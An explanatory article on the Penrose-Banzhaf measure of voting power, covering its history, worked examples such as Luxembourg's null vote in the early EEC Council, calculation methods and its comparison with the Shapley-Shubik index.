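# Penrose-Banzhaf voting power: pivot probabilities, weights and population in councils such as the EU Council

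## What is voting power, and why is it not the number of votes?

Voting power is the ability of a member of a voting body to affect what the body decides. The concept matters most where members cast unequal numbers of votes, as they do in shareholders' meetings, in the US Electoral College and in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws. The number of votes a member has can be a very poor guide to its power. The best-known alternative is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, named after the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and the American lawyer John Banzhaf. It is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome when all combinations of the other members' votes are equally likely.

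Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, starts from a council of three members who hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, since even the two smallest have 52 per cent together. The first member has more than three times as many votes as the third but no more power. Giving each member one vote and requiring two votes to pass a proposal would never change a result.

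### The basic terms

A *coalition* is any set of members who vote yes together, whether or not they agreed to do so beforehand. Three members can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one (everybody votes no) and the full council. A coalition is *winning* if it has enough votes to pass a proposal, and *losing* otherwise. The total weight that a proposal needs to pass is the *threshold*, which much of the literature calls the quota. A voting rule with fixed weights and a threshold is called *weighted voting*. In Napel's council, the three pairs and the full council win, and the other four coalitions lose.

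A member is *pivotal* if its vote decides the outcome, given how all the others vote. Suppose the 48 per cent member votes yes and the 37 per cent member votes no. The small member is pivotal, because a yes lifts the total to 63 per cent and a no leaves it at 48. If the two larger members both vote yes, they have 85 per cent and the small member's vote does not affect the outcome. The small member is pivotal in two of the four ways the other two can vote, namely when they disagree. The same is true of the other members, so the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is one half for all three.

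Voting power depends on the threshold as well as the weights. In the table, the weights stay at 48, 37 and 15 while the threshold rises.

| Threshold (per cent) | Winning coalitions | Position of the members |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50 | Any two members; all three | All equal |
| 60 | 48 + 37; 48 + 15; all three | 48 is a veto player |
| 75 | 48 + 37; all three | 48 and 37 are veto players; 15 is a null player |
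| 90 | All three only | All are veto players |

A *veto player* is a member without whom no coalition wins. A *null player* is never pivotal. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the third member is a null player, because the two larger members can pass anything they agree on and the third cannot get a proposal passed if either of them opposes it. A *dictator* can pass or block any proposal alone. None of the three members can be a dictator with these weights, but if the split were 52, 33 and 15 with a simple majority, the first member would be a dictator and the other two would be null players.

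Some rules that do not mention weights are still equivalent to weighted voting. In the UN Security Council, a proposal needs nine yes votes out of 15 and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. Napel shows that, if one ignores abstentions, this is the same as giving each permanent member seven votes and each other member one, with a threshold of 39. The five permanent members and any four others reach exactly 39. Without one permanent member, all the others together have only 38. Napel acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a permanent member can abstain without blocking a proposal. Other rules, including the EU Council's present one, cannot be expressed with a single list of weights. That is one reason to define power through winning coalitions, which every yes-or-no rule has.

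### Luxembourg, 1958 to 1973

The standard example of a null player is Luxembourg in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, which six countries founded in 1957. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* (1957) gave four votes each to Germany, France and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg, for a total of 17. Twelve votes were enough to adopt a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive.

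Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour. This was impossible because their weights were all even numbers, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number. With 10 votes a proposal failed even if Luxembourg supported it, and with 12 it passed without Luxembourg.

These weights lasted until the Community's first enlargement in January 1973. According to CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, Luxembourg then had two of the 58 votes, and the threshold was 41. Its share of the votes had dropped from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its vote could now decide whether a proposal passed, because the other five founding members together held 40 votes, one short of the threshold.

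People at the time tended to equate voting weight with power. In 1961, The Spectator's *The Treaty of Rome* listed the votes of the six countries as "weighted voting-power", with one vote for Luxembourg. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, credit Steven Brams and Paul Affuso with what was probably the first academic demonstration that Luxembourg had no voting power. It was published in 1976, three years after the voting rule had lapsed.

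Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, adds details that the textbook story leaves out. Where the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth country. Its vote was decisive in only this one of the 32 ways the other five could vote, so its Penrose-Banzhaf measure was 1/32, against 9/32 for each large country. Mayer also points out that every country had a veto until the end of 1965. In 1966, after a French boycott of the Council, Luxembourg's prime minister Pierre Werner proposed a compromise that in effect gave each country an informal veto over matters of vital national interest. It is therefore doubtful that the flaw ever did Luxembourg much harm.

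Mayer raises the possibility that Luxembourg's negotiators were counting on its neighbours when they signed the treaty. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already worked closely together, and the treaty explicitly allowed for their union. Suppose the three chose a common position by majority vote and then cast their five votes as a bloc. Luxembourg would be pivotal inside the bloc half the time. The bloc would be one of four players, any three of which could pass a proposal, so it would be pivotal with probability 3/8. Luxembourg would therefore be pivotal with probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, the same as Belgium or the Netherlands.

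Mayer concludes that Luxembourg was not a null player, which seems too strong as a correction of the textbooks. The calculation is sound, but it describes the treaty combined with an alliance. If the alliance had broken up, Luxembourg would again have had zero voting power on Commission proposals. Mayer partly concedes this, placing the bloc calculation somewhere between judging the voting rule and judging the politics.

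### Why leave out the politics?

*A priori voting power* is the power that follows from the voting rule alone, ignoring members' opinions and alliances. Real votes depend on both, and also on who argues well and who owes whom a favour. Napel accepts that a priori power may be little help in predicting a particular vote. The sociologist James Coleman likewise held in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) that analysing formal power can contribute to predictions of behaviour but is not enough by itself.

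Designing a voting rule is a different job from forecasting votes, because rules usually outlive the governments that agree them. Nobody drafting a rule can know which countries will be friends in thirty years, or what they will be voting on. Napel invokes the "veil of ignorance", the philosophers' device of choosing rules as if one did not know which position one would end up in. From behind the veil, it is sensible to ask how much influence each seat gives whoever occupies it. The same calculation shows who would gain and who would lose from a proposed change to the rule.

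In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) made a legal argument for separating inequality caused by the voting rule from inequality caused by how people vote. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little influence on elections because of how the neighbours choose to vote, and Banzhaf argued that no court or legislature should try to correct that. When the rule itself causes the inequality, however, the people who wrote the rule can rewrite it. Banzhaf thought the most a judge or legislature could do was to give every member the same number of opportunities to change the result.

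Treating all combinations of votes as equally likely is an assumption about how voters behave, and it is false in most real voting bodies. Penrose defended it by arguing that the decisions of elected representatives are hard to foresee, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. Banzhaf argued that no one can say in advance which combinations will occur most often. Both arguments are stronger for a voting rule that will be used for decades than for next month's meeting.

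Critics could also object that the measure depends on the few situations in which one voter can change the outcome. Banzhaf replied that one measures the strength of a rope at its breaking point.

### Found, lost and found again

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the distinction between voting power and number of votes to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. Martin feared that each state's members of the House of Representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would dominate. In a 1788 pamphlet he attacked the assumption that a bloc's power is the same as its size, and tried, rather crudely, to measure the difference. His general point was right, but Felsenthal and Machover calculated that if the 13 states had voted as blocs in the House, their power would have been almost exactly proportional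 to their size. The blocs never formed, and people forgot his argument.

The first scientific treatment was Penrose's article "The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting", published in 1946. The United Nations was new, many people hoped it would grow into a world government, and Penrose wanted to know how to divide votes fairly among nations of very different sizes. He concluded that each nation's power should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. He measured a member's power by how far its chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and observed that this is half its chance of being pivotal. In the council of three, a member who votes at random is on the winning side three times in four, which exceeds one half by a quarter. The member's chance of being pivotal is one half. In a 1952 book, Penrose doubled his figure, giving the measure used today.

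Almost nobody took up Penrose's article, although the archive listing for Wellcome Collection's *Statistics of Elections* includes two pages of notes on it by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that the article was neglected partly because the Cold War ended the hopes for world government that had made its question important. In 1954 the American game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their own index, derived from the theory of how players divide a prize, and for most scholars this became the starting point of the field.

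In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court ruled that electoral districts must give each citizen's vote equal worth as far as possible. One way to comply without redrawing a district was to give its representative more votes. Banzhaf attacked this solution in a 1965 article, and the analysis was soon applied to real bodies such as the county board of Nassau County, New York. He went through every combination of votes and counted those in which a given legislator could change the result. At that stage he expressly made no assumption about how likely the combinations were, though without some such assumption there is no reason to count them equally. By 1968 he was treating the combinations as "equally likely" and defining a person's power as the fraction of them in which that person could change the outcome. This was Penrose's measure of 1952, which Banzhaf had reached without knowing Penrose's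 work.

Two more scholars arrived at versions of Penrose's measure within a few years. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked how often a voter can expect to get the result he or she wants. His answer is Penrose's chance of being on the winning side, except that Rae left out the vote in which everybody says no, since somebody must have made the proposal. Coleman's paper, which the RAND Corporation issued in 1968, appeared as a book chapter in 1971. It distinguished the power to prevent action, which is the chance of being pivotal when a vote passes, from the power to initiate action, which is the chance of being pivotal when a vote fails. According to Felsenthal and Machover, neither Rae nor Coleman seems to have been aware of Banzhaf's work, let alone Penrose's.

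Napel calls Rae's and Coleman's versions inessential rescalings. That is fair for Rae's, but Felsenthal and Machover are right that Coleman's two figures contain extra information. If three members must be unanimous, each is pivotal with probability 1/4. Coleman's figures separate the power to block from the power to initiate. Each member has a power to prevent action of 1, because any of them could have stopped whatever passes. Each has a power to initiate action of only 1/7, because seven of the eight possible combinations of votes fail and a given member could have turned just one of them into a success.

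Felsenthal and Machover explain this forgetting mostly by politics. People become interested in voting power when someone is about to fix or change a set of weights, and they lose interest afterwards. The later history fits this explanation. American interest declined after the Supreme Court turned against weighted voting in decisions of the 1970s. Interest revived in Europe, where governments quarrelled over the Council's weights when the EU enlarged in 1995 and again before the Nice Treaty of 2001. It probably also mattered that the geneticist, lawyer, political scientist and sociologist who had each worked on the problem did not read the same journals. Penrose's name hardly appeared in the mainstream literature until the late 1990s, by which time most users of the measure knew it as the Banzhaf index.

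## How is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure defined, calculated and read?

Suppose a voting body has n members, and pick one of them. Each of the others votes yes or no, so their votes can fall in 2^(n−1) ways. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of the chosen member is the fraction of these ways in which its own vote decides the outcome:

> measure = (number of coalitions of the other members that lose without the member and win with it) ÷ 2^(n−1)

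Each coalition in the count is a *swing* for the member. Napel writes the count with a function v, which equals 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. For every coalition S that leaves out member i, the difference v(S with i) − v(S) is 1 if adding i turns S from losing to winning, and 0 if it doesn't change the outcome. The difference cannot be −1, because an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal. Adding up the differences gives the number of swings.

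### A body of five members

Napel's main example has five members, A to E, with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes respectively, and a threshold of 51. For each member, the other four can vote in 2^4 = 16 ways. A is pivotal if the others cast between 16 and 50 votes in favour. With fewer than 16, the proposal fails even with A's 35 votes, and with more than 50 it passes without them. The ranges for the other members are calculated in the same way.

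| Member | Pivotal if the others supply | Coalitions of the others in that range | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (35 votes) | 16 to 50 votes | B alone; B with one of C, D, E (3 ways); B with two of them (3); two of them without B (3); all three without B | 11/16 |
| B (20 votes) | 31 to 50 votes | A alone; A with one of C, D, E (3 ways); C, D and E together | 5/16 |
| C (15 votes) | 36 to 50 votes | A and D; A and E; B, D and E | 3/16 |

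D and E have the same weight as C, so their measures are also 3/16. B has a third more votes than C but two thirds more power. A has 1.75 times B's votes and 2.2 times its power.

### Why the values do not add up to 1

The five measures add up to 25/16, which is the average number of pivotal members in a vote. They would add up to 1 if exactly one member were pivotal in every vote, but often several are pivotal at once. If A, C and D vote yes and the other two vote no, the proposal passes with 65 votes, and it would have failed if any one of the three had voted no. If all five vote yes, nobody is pivotal. Of the 32 possible combinations of votes, five have no pivotal member, twelve have one, eight have two, six have three, and one, in which everybody except A votes yes, has four. The average is therefore 50/32, or 25/16.

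The sum is also the average margin by which members who get the result they voted for outnumber those who do not, as Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010) show in *A Probabilistic Synopsis of Binary Decision Rules*. In a body of five, this margin ranges from 5/16 under unanimity to 30/16 under simple majority with one vote per member.

Two members can be pivotal in the same vote, so the sum of the members' Penrose-Banzhaf measures is not the probability of any event. In *Annexations and Alliances*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) call it rather meaningless to treat this sum as the body's total influence and each member's measure as a share of it.

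Many users nevertheless divide each measure by the sum of all the measures to get the normalised Banzhaf index, which here is 11/25, 5/25 and 3/25, or 44, 20 and 12 per cent. Normalising keeps the ratios between members the same, so it does no harm if one only wants to know how much more powerful A is than B. But it discards the absolute level, which matters when comparing two voting rules.

Felsenthal and Machover give an example in their history of the subject. Three members must all agree to pass a proposal, and a fourth has no votes. Each of the three is pivotal with probability 1/4 and has a third of the normalised power. If the fourth member gains a vote and the threshold stays at three, each of the original three is pivotal with probability 3/8, more often than before, but its normalised power drops to a quarter. Reading this drop as a loss of influence is a mistake that was common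 for decades, and Felsenthal and Machover admit to having made it themselves. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley had warned in 1979 that normalising is "not as innocent as it seems".

### Deciding the outcome and getting one's way

Counting every combination equally amounts to assuming the random voting model, in which each voter votes yes or no with probability one half, independently of the others. A's measure of 11/16 means that if the other four members tossed coins to choose their votes, A's vote would decide the outcome 11 times in 16 on average. Real councils do not vote like that, so A's actual chance of deciding a given vote could be much higher or lower.

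*A Probabilistic Re-View* (Birkmeier and Pukelsheim, 2014) calls the measure a member's "influence probability", which describes it plainly. The two mathematicians taught the subject in Augsburg, where the German terms are *Stimmgewicht* for voting weight and *Stimmkraft* for voting power. German speakers stress the first syllable of both words and may mumble the rest, so listeners could miss the difference between weight and power, which is central to the subject.

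Penrose's link between power and success, meaning the chance of being on the winning side, is easy to derive. If a member is pivotal, it always gets its way. If it is not pivotal, the others have already settled the matter, and a member who votes at random agrees with them half the time. With a measure of β, the chance of success is therefore

> β + (1 − β)/2 = 1/2 + β/2

This comes to 27/32 for A, 21/32 for B and 19/32 for each of the small members. Even a null player gets the result it voted for half the time.

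This link needs an assumption that the measure itself does not, namely that A votes yes half the time. The measure depends only on how the others vote, but success also depends on how the member itself tends to vote. When A is not pivotal, the proposal passes regardless in one combination of the others' votes and fails regardless in four. If A always voted yes, it would get its way in 12 cases out of 16, and if it always voted no, in 15 out of 16. Its power would be the same either way, but it would succeed more often by always voting no, because this body rejects more than it passes. If A votes yes half the time, the two figures average out to 27/32.

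Birkmeier and Pukelsheim extend the link to bodies in which members may abstain. If every member abstains with probability t and otherwise votes yes or no by coin toss, a member's chance of voting for the eventual outcome is (1 − t)/2 + (1 − t)β/2, where β is now the chance that the member's switching from no to yes would change the result. When t = 0, this is the formula above.

### Coleman's three measures

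Coleman's *power to act* is a property of the whole body, defined as the share of all coalitions that are winning. The body of five has 13 winning coalitions out of 32. Twelve of them include A, and the other consists of B, C, D and E. The power to act is therefore 13/32, or about 41 per cent. It falls short of one half because the votes can tie. If A and any one of the small members vote against the other three, each side has 50 votes and neither can pass anything. Under unanimity the power to act would be only 1/32.

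A member's power to prevent action is its number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, and its power to initiate action is its number of swings divided by the number of losing coalitions. For A these are 11/13 and 11/19.

| Member | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Normalised index | Chance of success | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/16 | 44% | 27/32 | 11/13 | 11/19 |
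| B | 5/16 | 20% | 21/32 | 5/13 | 5/19 |
| C, D, E (each) | 3/16 | 12% | 19/32 | 3/13 | 3/19 |

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the power to prevent and the power to initiate, as Ruff and Pukelsheim note. It is also their weighted average, with the power to prevent weighted by the share of votes that pass and the power to initiate by the share that fail. For A this is 11/13 × 13/32 + 11/19 × 19/32 = 22/32. Felsenthal and Machover find it puzzling that Coleman never took this step, which uses only elementary probability and would have led him to Penrose's measure.

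The reverse conversion requires the power to act, as a small change to the rule shows. Suppose a tie counts as a pass, so the threshold is 50 instead of 51. Six more coalitions win, and the power to act rises from 13/32 to 19/32. All five Penrose-Banzhaf measures stay the same, but A's power to prevent drops to 11/19 and its power to initiate rises to 11/13. The Penrose-Banzhaf measures alone therefore don't show that the body has gone from rejecting well over half of all proposals to passing well over half.

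### When two members merge

If two members form a bloc, the measure of the bloc is exactly the sum of their two measures. The proof takes a few lines. Let a and b be the two members and X any coalition of the other n − 2. Write Xa for X joined by a, and so on. The swings that a can have on top of X, without b and with b, number

> [v(Xa) − v(X)] + [v(Xab) − v(Xb)]

and those of b number

> [v(Xb) − v(X)] + [v(Xab) − v(Xa)].

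In the total, v(Xa) and v(Xb) cancel, which leaves 2 × [v(Xab) − v(X)]. Adding this up over every X and dividing by 2^(n−1) gives the sum of the two members' measures. The bloc is one member of a body of n − 1, so its measure is the sum of v(Xab) − v(X) over every X, divided by 2^(n−2), which is the same value.

If C and D merge in the body of five, the new member has 30 votes and a measure of 6/16, twice the 3/16 that each had before. The rule does not extend to three members, because a merger changes the power of everyone outside it. When C and D merge, E's measure falls from 3/16 to 2/16. If E then joins them, the bloc has 6/16 + 2/16 = 8/16, less than the three members' original total of 9/16.

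The normalised index, by contrast, can fall when a member takes over another's vote. Suppose the weights are 6, 5 and five times 1, with a threshold of 11, and the largest member takes over the vote of one of the smallest. Its measure rises from 33/64 to 34/64, as it should, but its normalised index falls from 11/23 to 17/36. The four remaining small members have each doubled their power, from 1/64 to 2/64, so the largest member has more influence but a smaller share of the total. Felsenthal and Machover once took this "bloc paradox" as proof that the index was unsound, but later decided that it measured something different, namely relative power.

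Members who merge voluntarily must also decide how the bloc will vote. Each member's influence is then the probability that it is pivotal inside the bloc multiplied by the probability that the bloc is pivotal in the council. Mayer's calculation for Luxembourg and its neighbours used this rule. If C and D agree to support a proposal only when both favour it, each is pivotal inside the bloc with probability 1/2. The bloc is pivotal in the council with probability 6/16, so each member's influence is 1/2 × 6/16 = 3/16, the same as before. A bloc of two can never make both members more influential, because their probabilities of being pivotal inside it are either 1/2 each, or 1 for one member and 0 for the other.

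Larger blocs can benefit all their members, even when the bloc has less power than its members had in total. In Felsenthal and Machover's example, six members have one vote each and four votes are needed, so each member has a measure of 5/16. If three of them form a bloc, its measure is 14/16, less than their earlier total of 15/16. But if the three decide the bloc's position by majority vote, each has influence of 1/2 × 14/16 = 7/16, more than the 5/16 it had alone.

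This point once caused a dispute about the EU Council. The political scientists Lane and Mæland had calculated that if Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece voted as a bloc in the 15-member Council, their combined score on the normalised index would fall from 0.322 to 0.247. In 1999, Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover replied with the absolute measures. The bloc would be pivotal with probability 0.3555, and with majority voting inside it each country would have influence of 0.1333. On its own, Italy had 0.1129, Spain 0.0934, and Portugal and Greece 0.0594 each, so all four would gain. Garrett and Tsebelis had treated the normalised scores as shares of a fixed total, but the total changes when a bloc forms.

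### The axioms of Dubey and Shapley

Another way to justify a measure is to list properties that any reasonable measure should have and show that only one measure has them all. Dubey and Shapley did this in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), which also pointed out that theories in fields as far apart as sociology and electrical engineering were formally equivalent to Banzhaf's. They used four properties, or axioms:

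- *Anonymity.* Power depends on a member's role under the rule and not on its name. If two members swap roles, they swap power.
- *Null player.* A member who is never pivotal has zero power.
- *Transfer.* Take two voting rules for the same members. Form a stricter rule, under which a coalition must win under both, and a looser one, under which it need only win under either. A member's power under the original two rules must add up to its power under the stricter and looser ones.
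- *Scaling.* The values of all members must add up to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n−1).

*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) cites an equivalent version of the transfer axiom from 2005: if a rule changes so that more coalitions win, the change in each member's power depends only on which coalitions have become winning, not on the rest of the rule. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure has this property. Under any rule, when a single losing coalition becomes winning, each of its members gains a swing, because the coalition now wins with that member and loses without it. Each outsider loses a swing, because the coalition no longer needs that outsider to win.

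Lowering the threshold from 51 to 50, for example, adds six winning coalitions: A with one of C, D and E (three ways) and B with two of them (three ways). Every member belongs to three of the six and is outside the other three, so everyone gains three swings and loses three. A coalition with 50 votes could already block a proposal when the threshold was 51. The measures are therefore the same whether one counts the coalitions that can pass a proposal or those that can block one, a property known as self-duality.

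Napel sketches why only one measure satisfies the four axioms. Under the simplest kind of rule, a proposal passes if and only if all t members of a particular group support it. Everyone outside the group is a null player and gets zero. Anonymity gives the members of the group equal values, and scaling fixes each value at 1/2^(t−1). Any other rule combines such rules, one for each *minimal winning coalition*, a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. The transfer axiom then determines the values for the combination.

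In the council with 48, 37 and 15 votes and a simple majority, the minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs. The first member's measure is 1/2 for each of the two pairs it belongs to and 0 for the third, which add up to 1. Any two pairs combined make up the full council, for which each member's measure is 1/4. Subtracting 1/4 for each of the three combinations of two pairs and adding 1/4 back for the combination of all three gives 1 − 3/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the value found by counting.

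Hardly anyone would dispute anonymity or the null player axiom, but Felsenthal and Machover find nothing compelling about transfer as a condition on voting power, and Napel calls the scaling condition artificial. The scaling condition does come close to assuming the answer, since it refers to the swings that the measure counts. If one replaces it with a requirement that the values add up to 1, the only solution is the Shapley-Shubik index, which is based on the order in which members join a coalition. Ehud Lehrer offered a more natural fourth axiom in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988), which compares the sum of two players' values with the value of the single player they become when they merge. Even so, the better argument for the measure is that it is the probability of something one cares about. The axioms mainly help to show where it differs from rival measures.

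### Calculating the measure

The direct method is to test every coalition. Napel describes a convenient way to list them on a computer. Counting from 0 to 2^n − 1 in binary runs through every coalition of n members once, because the ones and zeros in each number can stand for the members who vote yes and no. For example, 21 is 10101 in binary and represents the coalition of the first, third and fifth members.

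A program can count every member's swings in a single pass through the coalitions, keeping only one tally for each member. Every winning coalition without A still wins if A joins it, so each one pairs with a winning coalition that includes A. The winning coalitions left unpaired all include A and would lose without A. The number of A's swings is therefore the number of winning coalitions with A minus the number without, which here is 12 − 1 = 11.

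Enumeration needs only a test of whether a coalition wins, so it works for any rule, including rules that no single list of weights can express. But the work doubles with each additional member. The 27 members of the EU Council can form about 134 million coalitions, which an ordinary computer handles easily. The 50 states and the District of Columbia, each voting as a bloc in the US Electoral College, can form more than 2 quadrillion. Checking a billion of these per second would take 26 days.

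For weighted voting, there is a much quicker method if many coalitions have the same total weight. It uses a *generating function*, a polynomial in which the exponents stand for numbers of votes. Each member with weight w contributes a factor (1 + x^w), where the 1 stands for a no vote and x^w for a yes vote. To find A's power, one multiplies the factors of the other four members:

> (1 + x^20)(1 + x^15)^3 = 1 + 3x^15 + x^20 + 3x^30 + 3x^35 + x^45 + 3x^50 + x^65

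The term 3x^35 means that three coalitions of the others have exactly 35 votes. A is pivotal if the others supply between 16 and 50 votes. The coefficients of x^20, x^30, x^35, x^45 and x^50 count these coalitions, and their sum is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11. Mann and Shapley used the method for the Electoral College in 1962. With 538 electoral votes, the polynomial has at most 539 terms, however many coalitions there are.

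Mann and Shapley had earlier used *Monte Carlo* sampling, drawing coalitions at random and recording how often each member is pivotal. This frequency is an unbiased estimate of the measure. With 10,000 draws, the standard error for a member like A is about half a percentage point, and halving it takes four times as many draws. The measure is harder to estimate well for members with very little power, since an error that is negligible for A may be large compared with their measure.

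No known method is fast for every set of weights. Prasad and Kelly proved that computing the measure is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P complete"). The class #P consists of counting problems in which each solution is easy to check, such as counting the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a given total. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and most computer scientists think that no algorithm can solve such problems quickly in all cases. Large, irregular weights cause the difficulty. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every coalition has a different total, so the polynomial has as many terms as there are coalitions. When the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, there are few different totals, so the calculation is easy.

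Kakimura and Terai (2025) give a faster algorithm in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*. For n members and a threshold of q, the best earlier algorithms took a number of steps proportional to n × q to calculate every member's measure. The new one takes a number proportional to n + q log q. For a company with 1,000 shareholders and a threshold of a million votes, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors.

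Their algorithm saves work by multiplying out the polynomial once for the whole body, then removing one member at a time. In the body of five, 19 coalitions have at most 50 votes. Four of these include A, whose 35 votes leave room for at most 15 more: A alone, and A with one of the three small members. Of the 15 without A, four have at most 15 votes and would still lose if A joined, so A is pivotal for the other 11. Removing a member with a small weight takes more additions and subtractions, but members with the same weight need only one calculation between them. Kakimura and Terai divide the number of swings by 2^n instead of 2^(n−1), so their values are half the ones given here, as Penrose's were in 1946.

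Large weights still slow the calculation. If each member state's weight were its exact population, for an EU total of roughly 450 million, a threshold of 65 per cent would require a polynomial with nearly 300 million coefficients. Enumerating the 134 million coalitions would be quicker.

Deciding whether removing at most k other members can reduce a member's measure is harder than computing the measure. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, give an example with weights 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and a threshold of 8. A member with two votes has a measure of 1/4. Removing a member with three votes lowers it to 3/16, while removing another member with two votes leaves it at 1/4. In general, one may have to search through a huge number of possible removals, and checking even one means solving a hard counting problem. The paper proves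 that the question is complete for the class *NP^PP*, which combines these two difficulties. The same is true if the aim is to keep the measure from rising or to keep it exactly the same.

They argue that this protects voting bodies against manipulation, because the software that often solves hard search problems in practice doesn't work on problems of this class. That may be true for bodies with many members and enormous weights, but it offers little protection to a council. Kaczmarek and Rothe mention Britain's departure from the EU as a motivation, but finding which single departure would weaken a given member of a council of 27 only requires repeating an easy calculation 26 times.

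## How does it differ from the Shapley-Shubik index?

The main alternative to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their model, the members of a body join the supporters of a proposal one at a time until everybody has joined. The member who brings the supporters to the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which that member is pivotal. Every ordering has exactly one pivotal member, so the values always add up to 1.

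The body of five with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and a threshold of 51 has 5! = 120 orderings. A is pivotal in the order C, B, A, D, E because it raises the total from 35 to 70. In all, A is pivotal in 54 orderings, B in 24, and C, D and E in 14 each. Their Shapley-Shubik indices are therefore 45 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B and 11.7 per cent each for C, D and E. The normalised Banzhaf index gave 44, 20 and 12 per cent.

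### Which coalitions count for more?

One can get the same values without listing orderings. If s members join before member i, they can do so in s! orders, and the n − s − 1 members who come after i can do so in (n − s − 1)! orders. The index is therefore a sum over i's swings, in which a swing with a coalition of s other members counts

> s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

In the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, every swing counts 1/2^(n−1). The table compares the two for the body of five.

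| Other members voting yes | Number of such coalitions | Shapley-Shubik weight of each | Penrose-Banzhaf weight of each | Swings of A | Swings of B | Swings of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/16 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A this gives 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 9/20.

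In the Shapley-Shubik index, a member is equally likely to come first, second or last in an ordering, so each coalition size has the same total weight of 1/n. There are few very small or very large coalitions, so each one has a large weight. In a body of 27, the single coalition of all 26 other members has as much weight as all 10,400,600 coalitions of 13 combined. Coleman objected to this, as Leech (2002) recounts in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, because it is hard to see why coalition size should matter when measuring a member's ability to turn defeat into victory.

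Veto players gain most from this weighting, since only they can be pivotal when everyone else votes yes. If one again ignores abstentions, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can be pivotal when eight to 14 of the other members vote yes. An elected member is pivotal only when exactly eight others do, the five permanent members and three elected ones, and coalitions of that size have almost the lowest weight in the Shapley-Shubik index. A permanent member's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is about ten times that of an elected member, while its Shapley-Shubik index is about 105 times as high. The ten elected members together have 16.5 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index and 1.9 per cent on the Shapley-Shubik index.

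### Straffin's two assumptions

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, compared the two indices as probabilities. Suppose each member votes yes with an unknown probability, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under the *independence* assumption, this probability is drawn separately for each member. Under the *homogeneity* assumption, it is drawn once and shared by all members.

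Independence leads to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, because each member's probability of voting yes averages one half and is unrelated to anyone else's, as if each member tossed a fair coin. Homogeneity leads to the Shapley-Shubik index. If the common probability is p, the chance that s particular members vote yes and the other n − s − 1 vote no is p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s−1). The average of this over all values of p is s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!, the weight in the formula above.

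For A in the body of five, the probability of being pivotal at a given p is

> p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p)

Suppose each of the other members independently votes yes with probability p. At p = 1/2, the probability that A's vote decides the outcome is 11/16, which is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. At p = 0.9 it is only 34 per cent, because a proposal that nearly everyone likes will usually pass whatever A does. The average over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 9/20, which is the Shapley-Shubik index.

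Under homogeneity, any two members vote the same way two-thirds of the time. Felsenthal and Machover therefore say that Straffin's route treats the voters as "identical clones" and that the result is not truly a priori. "Clones" is too strong for members who disagree a third of the time. Still, a voting rule contains no information about whether its users' opinions are correlated, so the case for assuming independence is that it adds the least to what one knows.

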